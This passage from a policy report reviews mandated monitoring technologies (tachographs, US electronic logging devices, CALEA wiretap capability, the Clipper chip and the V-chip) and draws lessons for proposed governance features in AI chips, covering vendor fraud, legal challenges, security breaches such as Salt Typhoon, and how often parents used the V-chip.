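| Digital | 1 May 2006 | No general retrofit |
| Smart, version 1 | 15 June 2019 | No general retrofit |
| Smart, version 2 | 21 August 2023 | International transport only: 31 December 2024 if analogue or digital; 18 August 2025 if smart version 1 |

Because there was no general retrofit, an analogue tachograph could still be in lawful international use in 2024, 18 years after new lorries had switched to digital. The replacement programme ended this use for vehicles crossing borders. Owners of version 1 devices had two years to replace them. Inspections were normally two years apart, so many owners could combine the replacement and an inspection in one workshop visit.

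On 1 July 2026, the tachograph requirement began to apply to vans over 2.5 tonnes in international transport or *cabotage*, which means carrying goods within a country where the haulier is not based. The earlier threshold was 3.5 tonnes, and vans used only for domestic transport are exempt, according to the European Labour Authority's *Driving and rest rules and compulsory tachographs apply to light commercial vehicles*. *Smart tachograph 2 (LCVs)*, from Ireland's Road Safety Authority, warned owners that workshop waits could be long if too many of them left the work until the deadline.

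Retrofitting works for lorries because a workshop can replace the recorder without changing the rest of the vehicle. Inspectors can then find vehicles that missed the deadline. A feature that needed only new firmware might reach AI chips already in use in a similar way, but one that depended on new circuitry would require replacing the chip.

### The American electronic logging device

Federal rules have limited the hours of interstate truckers since 1937, and truckers, their employers and their customers have evaded the limits ever since, as Levinson observes in *‘Data Driven’ Review*. For most of that time, the evidence of drivers' hours was a paper log that they filled in themselves.

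The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking safety, first tried to impose a rule requiring electronic recorders at companies with poor compliance records. In 2011 the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit struck down the rule because the agency had not dealt with the risk that companies would use the devices to harass drivers. In 2012 Congress ordered the agency to require logging devices much more widely. The agency published the resulting rule, *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents*, in the Federal Register in December 2015.

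An ELD connects to the truck's engine and automatically records when the truck is being driven, along with its location, engine hours and mileage. The driver enters other kinds of work by hand. Many ELDs consist of a small plug-in unit and an app on a phone or tablet, so a vendor can enter the market far more cheaply than a tachograph manufacturer can. The mandate applied to existing trucks as well as new ones, except those from model years before 2000.

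The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers who own their vehicles, had won the 2011 case and now challenged the new rule. It argued that Congress had asked for an automatic device, while this one relied partly on the driver's entries, and that continuous monitoring was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment. The Seventh Circuit rejected both arguments in 2016. It reasoned that any search would be reasonable in an industry as closely regulated as trucking. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. Vendors or owners of AI chips might contest whether the Seventh Circuit's reasoning applied to them, since computing has no comparable history of inspection.

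The mandate took effect in December 2017, and strict enforcement began on 1 April 2018. Companies that already used an older type of recorder could keep it until December 2019.

### Effects on hours, speeding and crashes

The Department of Transportation had forecast that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. In *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) used data from four million roadside inspections to examine what happened. Many large trucking companies had installed electronic logs before the deadline, but most small ones had not, so the researchers could compare changes at small companies with changes at large ones.

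Drivers complied with the limits on hours much more often, but they also sped and drove unsafely more often, and the mandate may have increased the overall number of crashes. The researchers draw on *offence displacement*, a theory from criminology in which people prevented from breaking one rule break another instead. Many truckers earn more when they cover more miles, so a driver who can no longer work an extra hour has a reason to drive faster.

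The evidence on crashes is the least certain. Crashes involving large trucks kill about 5,000 people a year in the United States, so the 26 deaths the government hoped to prevent are roughly 0.5% of the total. A reduction that small would be hard to distinguish from normal year-to-year variation. FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* reported that the government could not confirm that the mandate had improved safety.

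European tachographs record speed as well as time, which makes it harder for drivers to make up lost hours by speeding. A device that recorded only time would miss the speeding, and a meter on an AI chip could have a similar gap. If it counted only the computation in large training runs, for instance, a developer might split the work into smaller runs.

### Fraud by vendors and the overhaul of vetting

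Vendors could begin certifying their ELDs in February 2016, according to Transport Topics' *FMCSA Toughens ELD Certification Process*. The FMCSA added each self-certified device to a public registry from which trucking companies chose. Vendors needed this listing to enter the market, but no independent laboratory had to test the device first.

Self-certification works tolerably for seat belts because buyers want belts that work. The buyer of a logging device is the company it monitors, and some buyers want a device that lets them break the rules, so a dishonest vendor can win business from honest ones. In 1962 Newton Minow worried that television makers would fit a token tuner to save money, but with logging devices the customer may prefer a token device to a working one. AI chip vendors also sell to the companies that the proposed features would monitor.

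The FMCSA revoked 38 electronic logging devices (ELDs) in 2025, over 80% more than in 2024, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors* (2026). CDLLife's *Truckers back to paper logs as FMCSA removes 12 ELDs from* (2026) put the total since the start of 2025 at 79 by 20 May 2026. Two of the devices revoked that day shared an address and ownership with a third product, which court documents linked to alleged cheating at a company with 200 trucks, according to Overdrive's *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry*. Drivers at the company stated under oath that an on-demand editing service routinely gave them extra hours.

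On 12 November 2026 the FMCSA removed 133 devices, its largest removal so far. *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the agency revoked 121 and providers withdrew the other 12. The agency alleged that some providers had erased driving time at trucking companies' request or supplied false logs during roadside inspections. Some logs showed trucks travelling at up to 130 miles per hour. A vendor can also lose its listing for failing to meet registration or technical requirements, so some of the removed devices may not have been fraudulent.

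Such fraud also makes the evidence on compliance harder to interpret. Inspectors judge a driver's hours largely from the log, so some of the apparent improvement after 2017 may come from better falsification. It is unclear how much, and most of the cases that led to these revocations were discovered years after the period that Scott and colleagues studied.

Trucking companies have 60 days to replace a revoked device, after which inspectors may order their drivers off the road, according to FleetOwner's *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list* (2026). Honest customers of a bad vendor therefore bear part of the cost, though a replacement logging device is fairly cheap. A regulator that found a serious flaw in an AI chip's security feature would face a much harder choice, because revoking approval could idle billions of dollars' worth of hardware.

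In December 2025, the FMCSA tightened its procedure for listing ELDs, acknowledging that the old process had made it easier to register substandard devices or re-register revoked ones. Staff now verify a vendor's contact details, technical specifications and pictures of the device, and compare each application with the lists of active, inactive, revoked and pending devices (FreightWaves, *FMCSA overhauls vetting of truckers’ ELDs*). These checks should catch a revoked product returning under a new name, but they don't include the independent testing that a tachograph undergoes. The new procedure does not require third-party certification (Lockridge, 2025, *FMCSA Cracks Down on Fraudulent ELDs With New Vetting System*).

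In November 2026 the American Trucking Associations, the industry's largest trade group, called for independent certification of electronic logging devices, of the kind Canada already requires, according to *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification* (Lockridge, 2026). It cited an analysis by the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of inspectors and industry representatives, which found that fleets with tampering violations had a 56% higher rate of reportable crashes. The figure doesn't prove that tampering caused the extra crashes, since a company that falsifies logs may also neglect its brakes or hire reckless drivers. Law-abiding companies also have a commercial reason to support stricter checks, because rivals that cheat can promise faster deliveries at lower prices.

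Derek Barrs, who heads the FMCSA, said in October that changes to ELD certification were being developed, according to *FMCSA’s Barrs* (Garner-Bunch, 2026). The trade group believes the agency could adopt three of the group's six recommendations fairly quickly, without writing new regulations. As of mid-November, vendors were still certifying their own devices.

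## Wiretap capability in telephone networks, from 1994

In October 1994 the US Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which requires telephone companies to keep their networks capable of carrying out court-ordered wiretaps. The Act gave the police no new wiretapping powers. Around the same time, the Clinton administration tried to put an access feature into encrypted telephones without a law, using a component called the Clipper chip, but almost nobody outside the government bought it.

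Wiretap capability serves the authorities rather than the customer, as the recorder in a lorry does, but unlike the recorder it can do serious harm if the wrong person gains control of it.

### Why digital switching worried the FBI

Tapping a telephone used to mean finding the pair of copper wires that carried all calls to and from the suspect's home and attaching another pair. Call forwarding made this method miss calls, because the exchange redirected them before they reached the suspect's line. Mobile phones had no such line. The carrier's switch, the computer that connects calls, could copy mobile calls, but the switches of the early 1990s could handle only a few taps at once.

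The FBI told Congress of 183 cases in which technical obstacles had kept agencies from fully carrying out authorised surveillance. According to Judge Tatel's opinion in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2000), most involved limited mobile capacity or features such as call forwarding and speed dialling. American judges authorised 1,154 wiretaps in 1994, so the obstacles were not yet stopping most surveillance. The FBI was more worried about the future, because carriers and switch makers competed on price and features and had nothing to gain from making taps easier.

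The FBI had proposed a broader law in 1992, but no member of Congress would sponsor it. The version that passed two years later placed more limits on the government.

### What the Act required

Section 103 of the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994) lists four things that a carrier's equipment must be able to do when the government has a court order or other lawful authority:

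1. Isolate one subscriber's communications and let the government intercept them, without picking up anyone else's.
2. Isolate *call-identifying information*, meaning the dialling or signalling information that shows where a communication came from and where it went.
3. Deliver both to the government in a form that it can send on to a place of its own, away from the carrier's premises.
4. Do all this unobtrusively, while protecting the privacy of communications outside the order and the secrecy of the tap.

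The distinction between the first two reflects American surveillance law. To listen to a conversation, the police need a warrant based on probable cause. To collect only the numbers dialled, they need a *pen register* order, and an officer only has to certify that the information is relevant to a criminal investigation. A switch that sent too much under a pen register order would give the police the content of a call without a warrant.

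As a safeguard, Section 105 allows a tap inside a carrier's switching premises to start only with lawful authority and the deliberate action of one of the carrier's employees, so the police can't turn it on themselves.

CALEA is a performance mandate, because Section 103(b) bars law enforcement agencies from requiring a specific equipment design or from prohibiting a carrier or manufacturer from adopting any feature. Congress exempted private networks and "information services", a category that includes electronic messaging. Carriers do not have to decrypt a customer's communications unless they supplied the encryption and hold the information needed to undo it.

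No authority tests switches before they go on sale. The government can ask a court to enforce CALEA, and fines can reach $10,000 a day. But the court must first find that the police have no reasonable alternative and that compliance is reasonably achievable with available technology, or would have been if the company had acted in time. Congress wrote this limit into the text of CALEA, whereas the D.C. Circuit read a similar one into the television law in 1980, when it struck down the FCC's stricter noise standard.

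### How a duty on carriers reached the switch makers

CALEA's main duty falls on carriers, but they bought their switches from a few manufacturers, including Lucent, Nortel, Ericsson and Siemens. The Act requires carriers to consult their suppliers, and Section 106 requires the suppliers to provide the features carriers need to comply, "on a reasonably timely basis and at a reasonable charge".

The commercial pressure on manufacturers was probably stronger than the legal duty. A carrier that bought a switch without wiretap capability risked breaking the law, so a manufacturer that didn't offer it risked losing its American customers. Nortel of Canada, Ericsson of Sweden and Siemens of Germany all adapted their products. The law also gave switch makers guaranteed demand, because carriers had to buy the feature, whereas few buyers had wanted the tuner that television makers were forced to sell.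 Five software suppliers expected to earn $916 million from the basic capabilities.

A duty on companies that run large data centres could reach AI chip vendors in the same way, including foreign vendors that sell to those companies. It would have little effect on a vendor whose customers are all in countries without such a duty.

Under the safe harbour in section 107, a carrier complies with section 103, and a manufacturer with section 106, if it follows a published standard adopted by an industry association. Anyone who considers the standard deficient can ask the FCC to set a different one. Carriers and manufacturers must meet their underlying duties even if no standard exists. After two years of proceedings and long negotiations with the FBI, the Telecommunications Industry Association published the standard J-STD-025 in December 1997. It set out the features and protocols that carriers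 would use to pass calls and call-identifying information to the police.

Congress was more lenient with older equipment than European governments were with old tachographs. Carriers had to modify equipment installed by 1 January 1995 only if the government paid for the work. This exemption ended when the carrier replaced or significantly upgraded the equipment. Congress authorised $500 million for the payments over four fiscal years, while estimates of the total cost to carriers of the basic capabilities ranged as high as $4 billion.

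Much of the work on a digital switch was new software, which a manufacturer could write once and license to every carrier that used the model. The FBI therefore paid several manufacturers directly for nationwide licences. RCR Wireless, a trade publication, reported that the government appeared ready to cover the licence fee. A few contracts could cover the software for many carriers' switches, though the carriers still had to install and test it.

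### Missed deadlines and the FBI's punch list

Carriers were supposed to have the four capabilities by 25 October 1998. With the standard less than a year old, manufacturers did not have compliant products ready, and the FCC extended the deadline to 30 June 2000. CALEA also gave the Attorney General one year to announce how many simultaneous taps each area's networks should be able to handle, but the final notice did not appear until March 1998.

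Both sides of the surveillance debate then objected to the standard. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, asked the FCC to remove two features. One reported which antenna a mobile phone was using at the start and end of a call, which the group said would turn phones into tracking devices. The other covered *packet-mode* communications, which a network breaks into separately addressed packets. Carriers would provide both the address and the contents of each packet, so a pen register order might yield material that should require a warrant.

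The Justice Department and the FBI argued that the standard did too little. They asked for nine more capabilities, known as the *punch list*. In its *Third Report and Order* (1999), the FCC kept everything in J-STD-025 and added six of the nine. Four of those additions ended up in court:

| Capability | What the police would receive |
|---|---|
| Dialled-digit extraction | Every digit pressed after a call connects |
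| Conference-call information | The numbers of all parties, and signals showing who joined, went on hold or dropped out |
| Subject-initiated signals | The suspect's use of features such as call forwarding and call waiting |
| Network signals | Busy tones, message-waiting indicators and similar signals sent to the suspect's phone |

Telephone companies, concerned mainly about cost, sued together with privacy groups. In August 2000 the D.C. Circuit cancelled all four additions and sent them back to the FCC. Judge Tatel wrote that the FCC had never explained how a busy tone or a caller on hold met the statutory definition of call-identifying information. Congress had given the industry the first chance to write the standard, so the FCC could not rewrite it without showing how it was deficient.

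The FCC also had to use cost-effective methods. The software suppliers estimated that the punch list would bring them another $414 million, 45% on top of what they would earn from the basic standard. The FCC called the extra cost "not so exorbitant" as to rule the capabilities out, but its lawyer could not tell the judges what cost would be too high.

The most serious problem was privacy. The digits a caller presses after a call connects may be telephone numbers, such as those dialled through a calling card service, but they may also be bank account numbers, voicemail passwords or prescription numbers. The FCC acknowledged that carriers could not separate the telephone numbers from the rest, but still required carriers to hand over all the digits under a pen register order. Its lawyer told the court that the FCC had addressed privacy with "a little bit of hand wringing and worrying".

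The judges let the antenna and packet features stand. The Justice Department had conceded that a pen register order alone did not entitle the police to a phone's location. The FCC had also rejected a request from the New York Police Department for more precise tracking throughout each call.

When the case returned to the FCC, the Justice Department argued that making a switch compliant accounted for most of the expense, with or without the four extra capabilities. The FCC (2002) then found that the Act authorised all four and ordered carriers to provide them by 30 June that year. The industry's victory forced the FCC to give better reasons but did not change what carriers had to build.

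The safe harbour also gave manufacturers only limited certainty. For more than four years after J-STD-025 appeared, companies that followed it could not be sure that the requirements would stay the same. A safe harbour for AI chips would have the same weakness if a government agency could reopen the standard whenever it wanted to require more.

### The extension to broadband and internet telephony

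By 2004 many calls and most data were moving to services that the original mandate did not clearly cover. The Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration told the FCC that providers without intercept capability were already compromising important surveillance.

CALEA lets the FCC treat a provider as a telecommunications carrier if its service replaces a substantial part of local telephone service and including it is in the public interest. In 2005 the FCC applied this provision to broadband providers and to services that connect internet calls with the ordinary telephone network. It included broadband providers because broadband had replaced the phone line as the way to reach the internet. Both groups had until May 2007 to comply.

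Universities and other opponents objected that broadband was an "information service", which Congress had expressly excluded from CALEA. Three years earlier, the FCC had put broadband in that category under a different statute, the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which defined the term almost identically. The FCC answered that, under CALEA, broadband had both a telecommunications part and an information part, and that the mandate covered only the telecommunications part.

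The D.C. Circuit upheld the FCC's extension of CALEA to broadband by two votes to one in *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006). Judge David Sentelle wrote that CALEA and the Telecommunications Act of 1996 had different purposes and structures. CALEA excludes companies only "insofar as" they provide information services, which leaves room for a mixed service. Judge Harry Edwards dissented, arguing that broadband was simply an information service. His reading is closer to the ordinary sense of the exclusion, but it would have let carriers escape the mandate by moving their calls to the internet.

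Universities kept the exemption for their internal networks, but not for the equipment that connected those networks to the public internet.

Verizon, which already had to comply as a telephone company, intervened on the government's side. Whatever its reasons, a company that has paid for a mandated feature gains if the mandate also covers its newer competitors. Some AI chip vendors might likewise support a mandate once they have built the required feature.

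CALEA made wiretap capability nearly universal among American carriers, but much private conversation has since moved to messaging apps and other services that the Act does not cover, even after its extension. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipient hold the keys, so a carrier has nothing readable to hand over. The FBI has complained for more than a decade that its surveillance is "going dark".

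### The Clipper chip, 1993–1996

The government had tried to deal with encryption separately. In April 1993 the White House announced Clipper, a chip that would encrypt telephone calls strongly but let the police decrypt them. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects those of the US government, had designed the chip's encryption method and kept it secret. AT&T had been preparing to sell a telephone encryption device with a conventional cipher but agreed to use Clipper instead.

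The scheme relied on *key escrow*, in which a third party keeps a copy of a secret key. Every chip had its own permanent key, and two government agencies each held one part of a copy. At the start of a call, the two phones agreed on a temporary key to encrypt the conversation. The chip then sent a 128-bit access field, encrypted with a key that all the chips shared. The field contained the chip's serial number, a 16-bit checksum, and the temporary key, itself encrypted with the chip's permanent key.

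To listen in, the police would record the call and open the access field to find the serial number. They would show their legal authority to the two agencies, combine the two parts of the permanent key, and use it to unlock the temporary key and then the conversation. To stop users from leaving the field out, the receiving chip was designed to decrypt a call only if the checksum was valid.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, showed that the 16-bit checksum protecting Clipper's access field was too weak. About one in 65,536 made-up fields would pass the check by chance, and Blaze's equipment could find one in an average of 42 minutes. Someone who used such a field would still get Clipper's encryption, but the police could not use the field to decrypt the communication.

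The government adopted Clipper in February 1994 as a voluntary standard for its own telephones, and no law required anyone to use it. The government hoped that federal purchases would create a mass market. The United States then controlled strong encryption as a munition, and the administration promised that Clipper products would get export approval much more easily than rival ones.

These inducements were not enough. Buyers gained nothing from the government holding a key, and 80% of Americans in a 1994 poll for *Time* and CNN opposed the scheme. Foreign customers had even less reason to buy a phone whose calls the US government could decrypt, so permission to export it was worth little. Manufacturers would have had to add a special chip to every product and rely on a secret cipher that outside experts could not examine. Encryption software ran on ordinary computers without an extra chip,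 and one such program, PGP, had been available for free since 1991.

The scheme also would not have caught careful criminals, who could lawfully buy other devices. Federal agencies bought several thousand of AT&T's devices, but few other customers did. By 1996 the administration had turned to other forms of key escrow, which also failed, and in 2000 it relaxed most of the export controls. Nvidia now cites the episode to argue against government-controlled features in its AI chips.

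The contrast between Clipper and CALEA suggests that procurement and export favours are weak substitutes for a binding rule when customers dislike the feature. CNAS's suggestion of better export access for secure AI chips relies partly on the same kind of favour, though that access would be worth more if foreign customers had no good alternative to American chips. But the two cases differed in other ways. CALEA left the design to industry and the controls with the carrier, whereas Clipper was a secret government design with the keys in government hands. A law requiring Clipper would have put the chip in more telephones, but people could still have encrypted their messages with software.

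### The argument that an access feature becomes a target

Law enforcement's case for CALEA is that a court order should not fail because of how a company designed its switch. Judges already decided when the police could listen, and Congress intended the Act to preserve the police's existing access. A uniform rule also prevents criminals from choosing a carrier that cannot carry out a tap. Section 105 requires a carrier employee to take part in activating any tap at the switch.

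Security researchers object that the wiretap function would also be extremely valuable to a spy. It copies selected calls, sends them elsewhere and hides this from the person under surveillance, so an intruder who gains control of it does not have to build these capabilities. A mandate puts the function in every network, including those of carriers with poor security. Susan Landau, a computer scientist who studies surveillance, has written that the NSA found security problems in every CALEA-compliant switch it tested.

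Events in Greece supported the researchers. Vodafone's Greek network used Ericsson switches, whose software included interception functions that Ericsson supplied to carriers worldwide. From 2004 until March 2005, unknown intruders used these functions to copy the calls of about 100 people, including the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, and several ministers. Vodafone had not yet bought the companion software that carriers use to manage and record lawful taps, so it had no such record of the intruders' taps. The taps were discovered only after a fault in the intruders' software disrupted some text messages.

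The Greek case shows how a feature built to meet some countries' laws can be present in another country without the controls meant to go with it. It was not a failure of CALEA, which does not apply in Greece. AI chip vendors also sell the same designs in many countries, so a function that one government required could easily end up in chips elsewhere.

### Salt Typhoon

In autumn 2024, news reports revealed that a Chinese state-sponsored group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into American telephone companies. The FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, confirmed in November that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied information subject to court-ordered law enforcement requests. The FBI (2025) repeated that finding the following April, when it asked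 the public for information about the hackers.

By December 2024 the campaign had affected about 80 providers in the United States and abroad, according to Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). In August 2025 the FBI counted at least 200 American organisations among the victims. A foreign government that can see which numbers the police are monitoring may learn which of its spies are under suspicion, so the intrusion could have damaged counterintelligence even if nobody listened to any calls.

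People disagree about how much of this to blame on CALEA. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, wrote that the hack succeeded by exploiting a system that the law had required carriers to create. EPIC's *FCC Signals Possible Update to Wiretap Regulations in Light of Massive Breach* (2024) noted that experts had criticised this vulnerability for years.

A senior FBI official gave reporters a different account, saying that the intruders had reached the wiretap systems but had not necessarily used them to get in. Nextgov reported that in two companies investigators had examined, the intruders explored other parts of the network before moving to the wiretap equipment. Officials also said that earlier press reports had wrongly presented the wiretap system as the group's focus, when it was "one of several targets", according to The Record's *FBI, CISA say Chinese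 hackers are still lurking in US telecom systems*.

The FBI has an interest in defending a law it asked for, but its account is more specific than EPIC's and fits the range of data the intruders took. Carriers keep call records for billing and running their networks, so Salt Typhoon could have stolen those even if CALEA had never existed. The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of the researchers' argument. In the cases described, the wiretap systems held information valuable to the intruders but were not how they got in.

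Critics of CALEA found the response ironic. As EPIC pointed out, the FBI recommended that Americans switch from ordinary text messages to end-to-end encrypted ones, which are the messages CALEA does least to help the police read.

The same argument applies more to some proposed AI chip features than to others. A false location report would help a smuggler, and a leaked one would reveal roughly where a chip is. A remotely controlled usage limit would be more dangerous, because an intruder who obtained the keys might be able to shut down a rival's data centres. Offline licensing would still need strong protection for the keys used to issue licences.

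### Who has to secure the wiretap systems

CALEA has detailed requirements for what a wiretap system must do but few for how well a carrier must defend it. In January 2025, five days before the change of administration, the FCC tried to address this by reinterpreting section 105. It reasoned that because a tap may start only with lawful authority, carriers must also prevent every other kind of interception. According to EPIC's *FCC Initiates Rulemaking to Secure Government Wiretap System* (2025), that duty covered both the equipment carriers chose and how they managed their networks.

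The ruling took effect immediately. The FCC said that carriers were unlikely to satisfy it without basic precautions such as changing default passwords, requiring more than a password to log in and fixing known flaws. These measures had to cover the whole company, because an intruder could enter through an office computer and move from there towards the switches. In effect, the FCC was adding robustness rules to a mandate that had operated with few of them for a quarter of a century. It also proposed that a wide range of communications companies adopt formal cybersecurity plans.

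On 20 November 2025, under a new chairman, the FCC voted 2–1 to rescind the ruling and withdraw the proposal. In its order, *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), the FCC reasoned that Section 105 covers interception within a carrier's "switching premises", not its entire business. It added that courts have understood interception to mean capturing communications as they happen, whereas many of the precautions also protect stored data. The FCC also concluded that it could not enforce its view of CALEA without first making rules, and that it should have asked for public comment.

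On policy grounds, the new majority considered the ruling vague and too uniform for carriers of different sizes and risks. It preferred voluntary cooperation, and pointed to carriers' promises to repair vulnerable equipment faster, tighten access controls and share more information about threats. The carriers' trade groups welcomed the decision to rescind the ruling in USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), calling the January rules "prescriptive and counterproductive". Commissioner Gomez disagreed in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025), saying Salt Typhoon had shown how few incentives companies had to fix the weaknesses behind it.

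The FCC's narrower reading of section 105 is persuasive, since Congress seems to have written it to control who could start a tap, at a time when few people imagined a foreign government breaking into a carrier's computers. The FCC's confidence in voluntary measures is less convincing. Carriers were already free to fix their security flaws, yet the FCC acknowledged in the same order that Salt Typhoon had relied on publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, and that attackers were still exploiting some of them.

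In September 2026, senators from both parties proposed a voluntary framework of security practices with independent certification (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*). Two months later, *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reported that the US government had been warned roughly four years earlier that weaknesses in the country's telephone networks had created a "perilous" situation. Carriers must still provide the wiretap capability. Older FCC rules require them to supervise the employees who operate it and keep records of each tap, but the broader duty to secure their networks, which the FCC announced in January 2025, no longer applies.

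## The V-chip in televisions, from 1996

In 1996 the US Congress required new televisions to include a feature, soon known as the V-chip, that lets parents block programmes by their ratings. By January 2000 the requirement covered every new set with a screen of 13 inches or more. A V-chip has no effect until a parent switches it on, which most parents never did, whereas a telephone company can run a wiretap without the customer's help.

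### How the V-chip blocks a programme

An analogue television signal includes lines that never appear on the screen because they arrive between one picture and the next. One of these, line 21, already carried captions for deaf viewers, and broadcasters used spare room on it to send a code for each programme's rating. The television compares the code with a limit a parent sets through an on-screen menu. If the rating exceeds the limit, the television mutes the sound, blanks the picture and removes the captions.

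The age ratings run from TV-Y, for all children, through TV-Y7, TV-G, TV-PG and TV-14 to TV-MA, for mature audiences only. Broadcasters can add labels for violence (V), sexual situations (S), coarse language (L), suggestive dialogue (D) and fantasy violence in children's programmes (FV). Parents can block programmes by age rating, label or both. A parent who blocks TV-PG programmes with violence can also have the set automatically block violent programmes rated TV-14 and TV-MA.

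Digital televisions don't use line 21. They read the ratings from other data in the broadcast and respond in the same way.

### The law and the deadlines

Section 551 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 extended the FCC's existing powers over television tuners to cover the V-chip. It applied to sets made in the United States or shipped across state lines, and required them to read ratings sent on line 21. The FCC's *Technical Requirements to Enable Blocking of Video Programming based on Program Ratings* (1998) set out the details.

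The FCC first proposed that half of each manufacturer's models include a V-chip by July 1998 and the rest by July 1999. Manufacturers replied that a new television took 18 to 24 months to design and that they could not start until the rules were final. The FCC moved the deadlines to 1 July 1999 for half of the models and 1 January 2000 for all sets. Because the first deadline applied to models rather than units, a manufacturer could have met it with V-chips in fewer than half of the televisions it sold.

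A computer sold with a television tuner and a large enough monitor also had to comply. Philips asked the FCC to exempt sets in hotels, hospitals and airports, warning of chaos if one hotel guest's settings blocked the next guest's programmes. The FCC refused because Congress had exempted only small screens.

### Why manufacturers complied

The V-chip was cheap, at perhaps $5 to $20 a set, according to a spokesman for the manufacturers' association cited in CBS News' *V-Chips For The Next Generation*. Since 1993, televisions of 13 inches or more had been required to have a circuit to decode captions from line 21 of the broadcast signal, so they already contained much of the hardware the V-chip needed.

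Manufacturers also knew what to build because their trade association had written the standard for caption data and extended it to ratings in October 1997. Everyone who commented on the choice of standard supported this one, and the FCC made it compulsory. As with UHF tuners, a common deadline kept rivals from undercutting one another.

The FCC also rejected several ideas that would have made compliance harder for manufacturers. Some groups wanted televisions to accept additional rating systems, including one based on medical research into harm at each stage of childhood. Manufacturers objected that this would raise costs and confuse parents, and the FCC agreed. But since 2006 it has required digital televisions to be able to respond to changes in the ratings. The FCC also didn't require tests of the blocking function, because manufacturers could easily establish compliance while designing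 the set.

The FCC did not set rules on how hard the V-chip must be for a child to defeat. It reasoned that manufacturers had every incentive to give customers what they wanted. That is plausible for the V-chip because parents who buy a television want the lock to work, unlike some buyers of logging devices.

### What the law left to broadcasters and parents

Congress gave the television industry a year to write its own rating system. If it did not, the FCC would draw one up. The broadcasting, cable and film associations wrote the system described above, and the FCC accepted it in March 1998.

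Networks and producers rate their own programmes. According to the Motion Picture Association, NAB and NCTA's *Joint Comments re TV Ratings System and the Oversight Monitoring Board* (2026), network employees follow each programme from script to final cut and rate every episode. These employees know the programme well, but a severe rating could reduce their employer's audience.

Using the ratings was voluntary, and NBC, one of the largest networks, at first declined to use the content labels. FCC Commissioner Gloria Tristani pointed out that parents who set the V-chip to block the violence label might not realise that it would still let through violent programmes on NBC. The FCC also relied on broadcasters' and cable companies' promises to transmit the codes. In 1999 it had to set up a task force, and one of its main goals was to make sure they did, according to the FCC's *Report of the V-Chip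 Task Force* (1999).

For the V-chip to work, parents had to know it existed, understand the ratings, find the right menu and choose a limit. Some AI chip features would also depend on people other than the vendor. A chip's ability to respond to location checks is of little use unless someone runs the servers, sends the requests and investigates suspicious responses.

### How many parents used it

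An inspector can tell whether a feature is installed by examining the product, but researchers had to ask parents to find out whether anyone used the V-chip.

The Kaiser Family Foundation, a health research charity, surveyed 800 parents of children aged 2 to 17 by telephone in May and June 2001 and published the results in *Few Parents Use V-Chip to Block TV Sex and Violence* (2001). 40% of the parents owned a television with a V-chip. Only 47% of those knew they had one, and 36% of those who knew had programmed it. These figures imply that about 7% of all parents surveyed had programmed a V-chip.

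The Kaiser Family Foundation surveyed 1,001 parents again in July and August 2004 and found that 15% of all parents had used the V-chip (*Parents, Media and Public Policy*, 2004). A later survey of 1,008 parents, reported by Lincoln Daily News (2007), found that most V-chip owners were still unaware of it.

| Kaiser survey | V-chip owners who knew they had one | Share of those parents who had used it |
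|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 47% | 36% |
| 2004 | – | 42% |
| 2007 | About 40% | Nearly half |

Use rose mainly because more homes had a recent television. Awareness among owners did not improve in six years.

*Parents' Use of the V-Chip to Supervise Children's Television Use* (Jordan and Woodard, 2003) describes a field experiment by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. The experiment came closer than surveys can to showing what would happen if every family had a V-chip and knew about it. The researchers recruited 150 Philadelphia-area families with children aged 7 to 10 and randomly assigned them to three groups. Fifty-eight families received a new 27-inch television, and the researchers explained the ratings and showed the mothers how to program the V-chip. Another 52 families got the same set and a quick tour of its features, including the parental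 controls menu. The remaining 40 received money instead. The researchers disguised the purpose of the study, and only 11% of parents guessed it.

A year later, nine of the 110 families with new televisions had the V-chip switched on. Another 14 had got it working and then turned it off, and ten had tried and failed to make it work. The other 77, or 70%, said they had never used it. Five families in the group without free televisions bought a set with a V-chip during the year, but only two realised they had the chip, and none used it.

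Training made a modest difference at best. Of the families who received it, 36% tried the V-chip, compared with 23% of those who had only the tour. Jordan and Woodard call the difference significant, but a simple test suggests that groups this small would show a gap that large by chance about 13% of the time. Even with training, only about 10% of families were using the V-chip at the end.

### Why so few parents used it

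Many parents did not know their television had a V-chip. Over a third of the families in the Annenberg study with new sets said their television could not block programmes by rating, although the researchers had told them in person that it could.

Other families could not get through the menus. A parent had to work through at least five of them, each of which soon disappeared from the screen, and then lock the settings with a password. Several families missed this last step and didn't know that their settings had no effect. Only 27% of mothers felt able to set the V-chip to block violent TV-MA programmes. More families tried and failed to get the V-chip working than were using it after a year, so better menus alone might have doubled its use.

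To remove the menus as an obstacle, the researchers programmed the V-chip for 28 families and asked them to leave it on for a month. The mothers' median satisfaction rating was 8 out of 10. Sixteen said they were very likely to continue using it, seven somewhat likely and two not at all likely. These families had agreed to keep the V-chip on, so they may have been keener than average, and their answers did not commit them to continuing.

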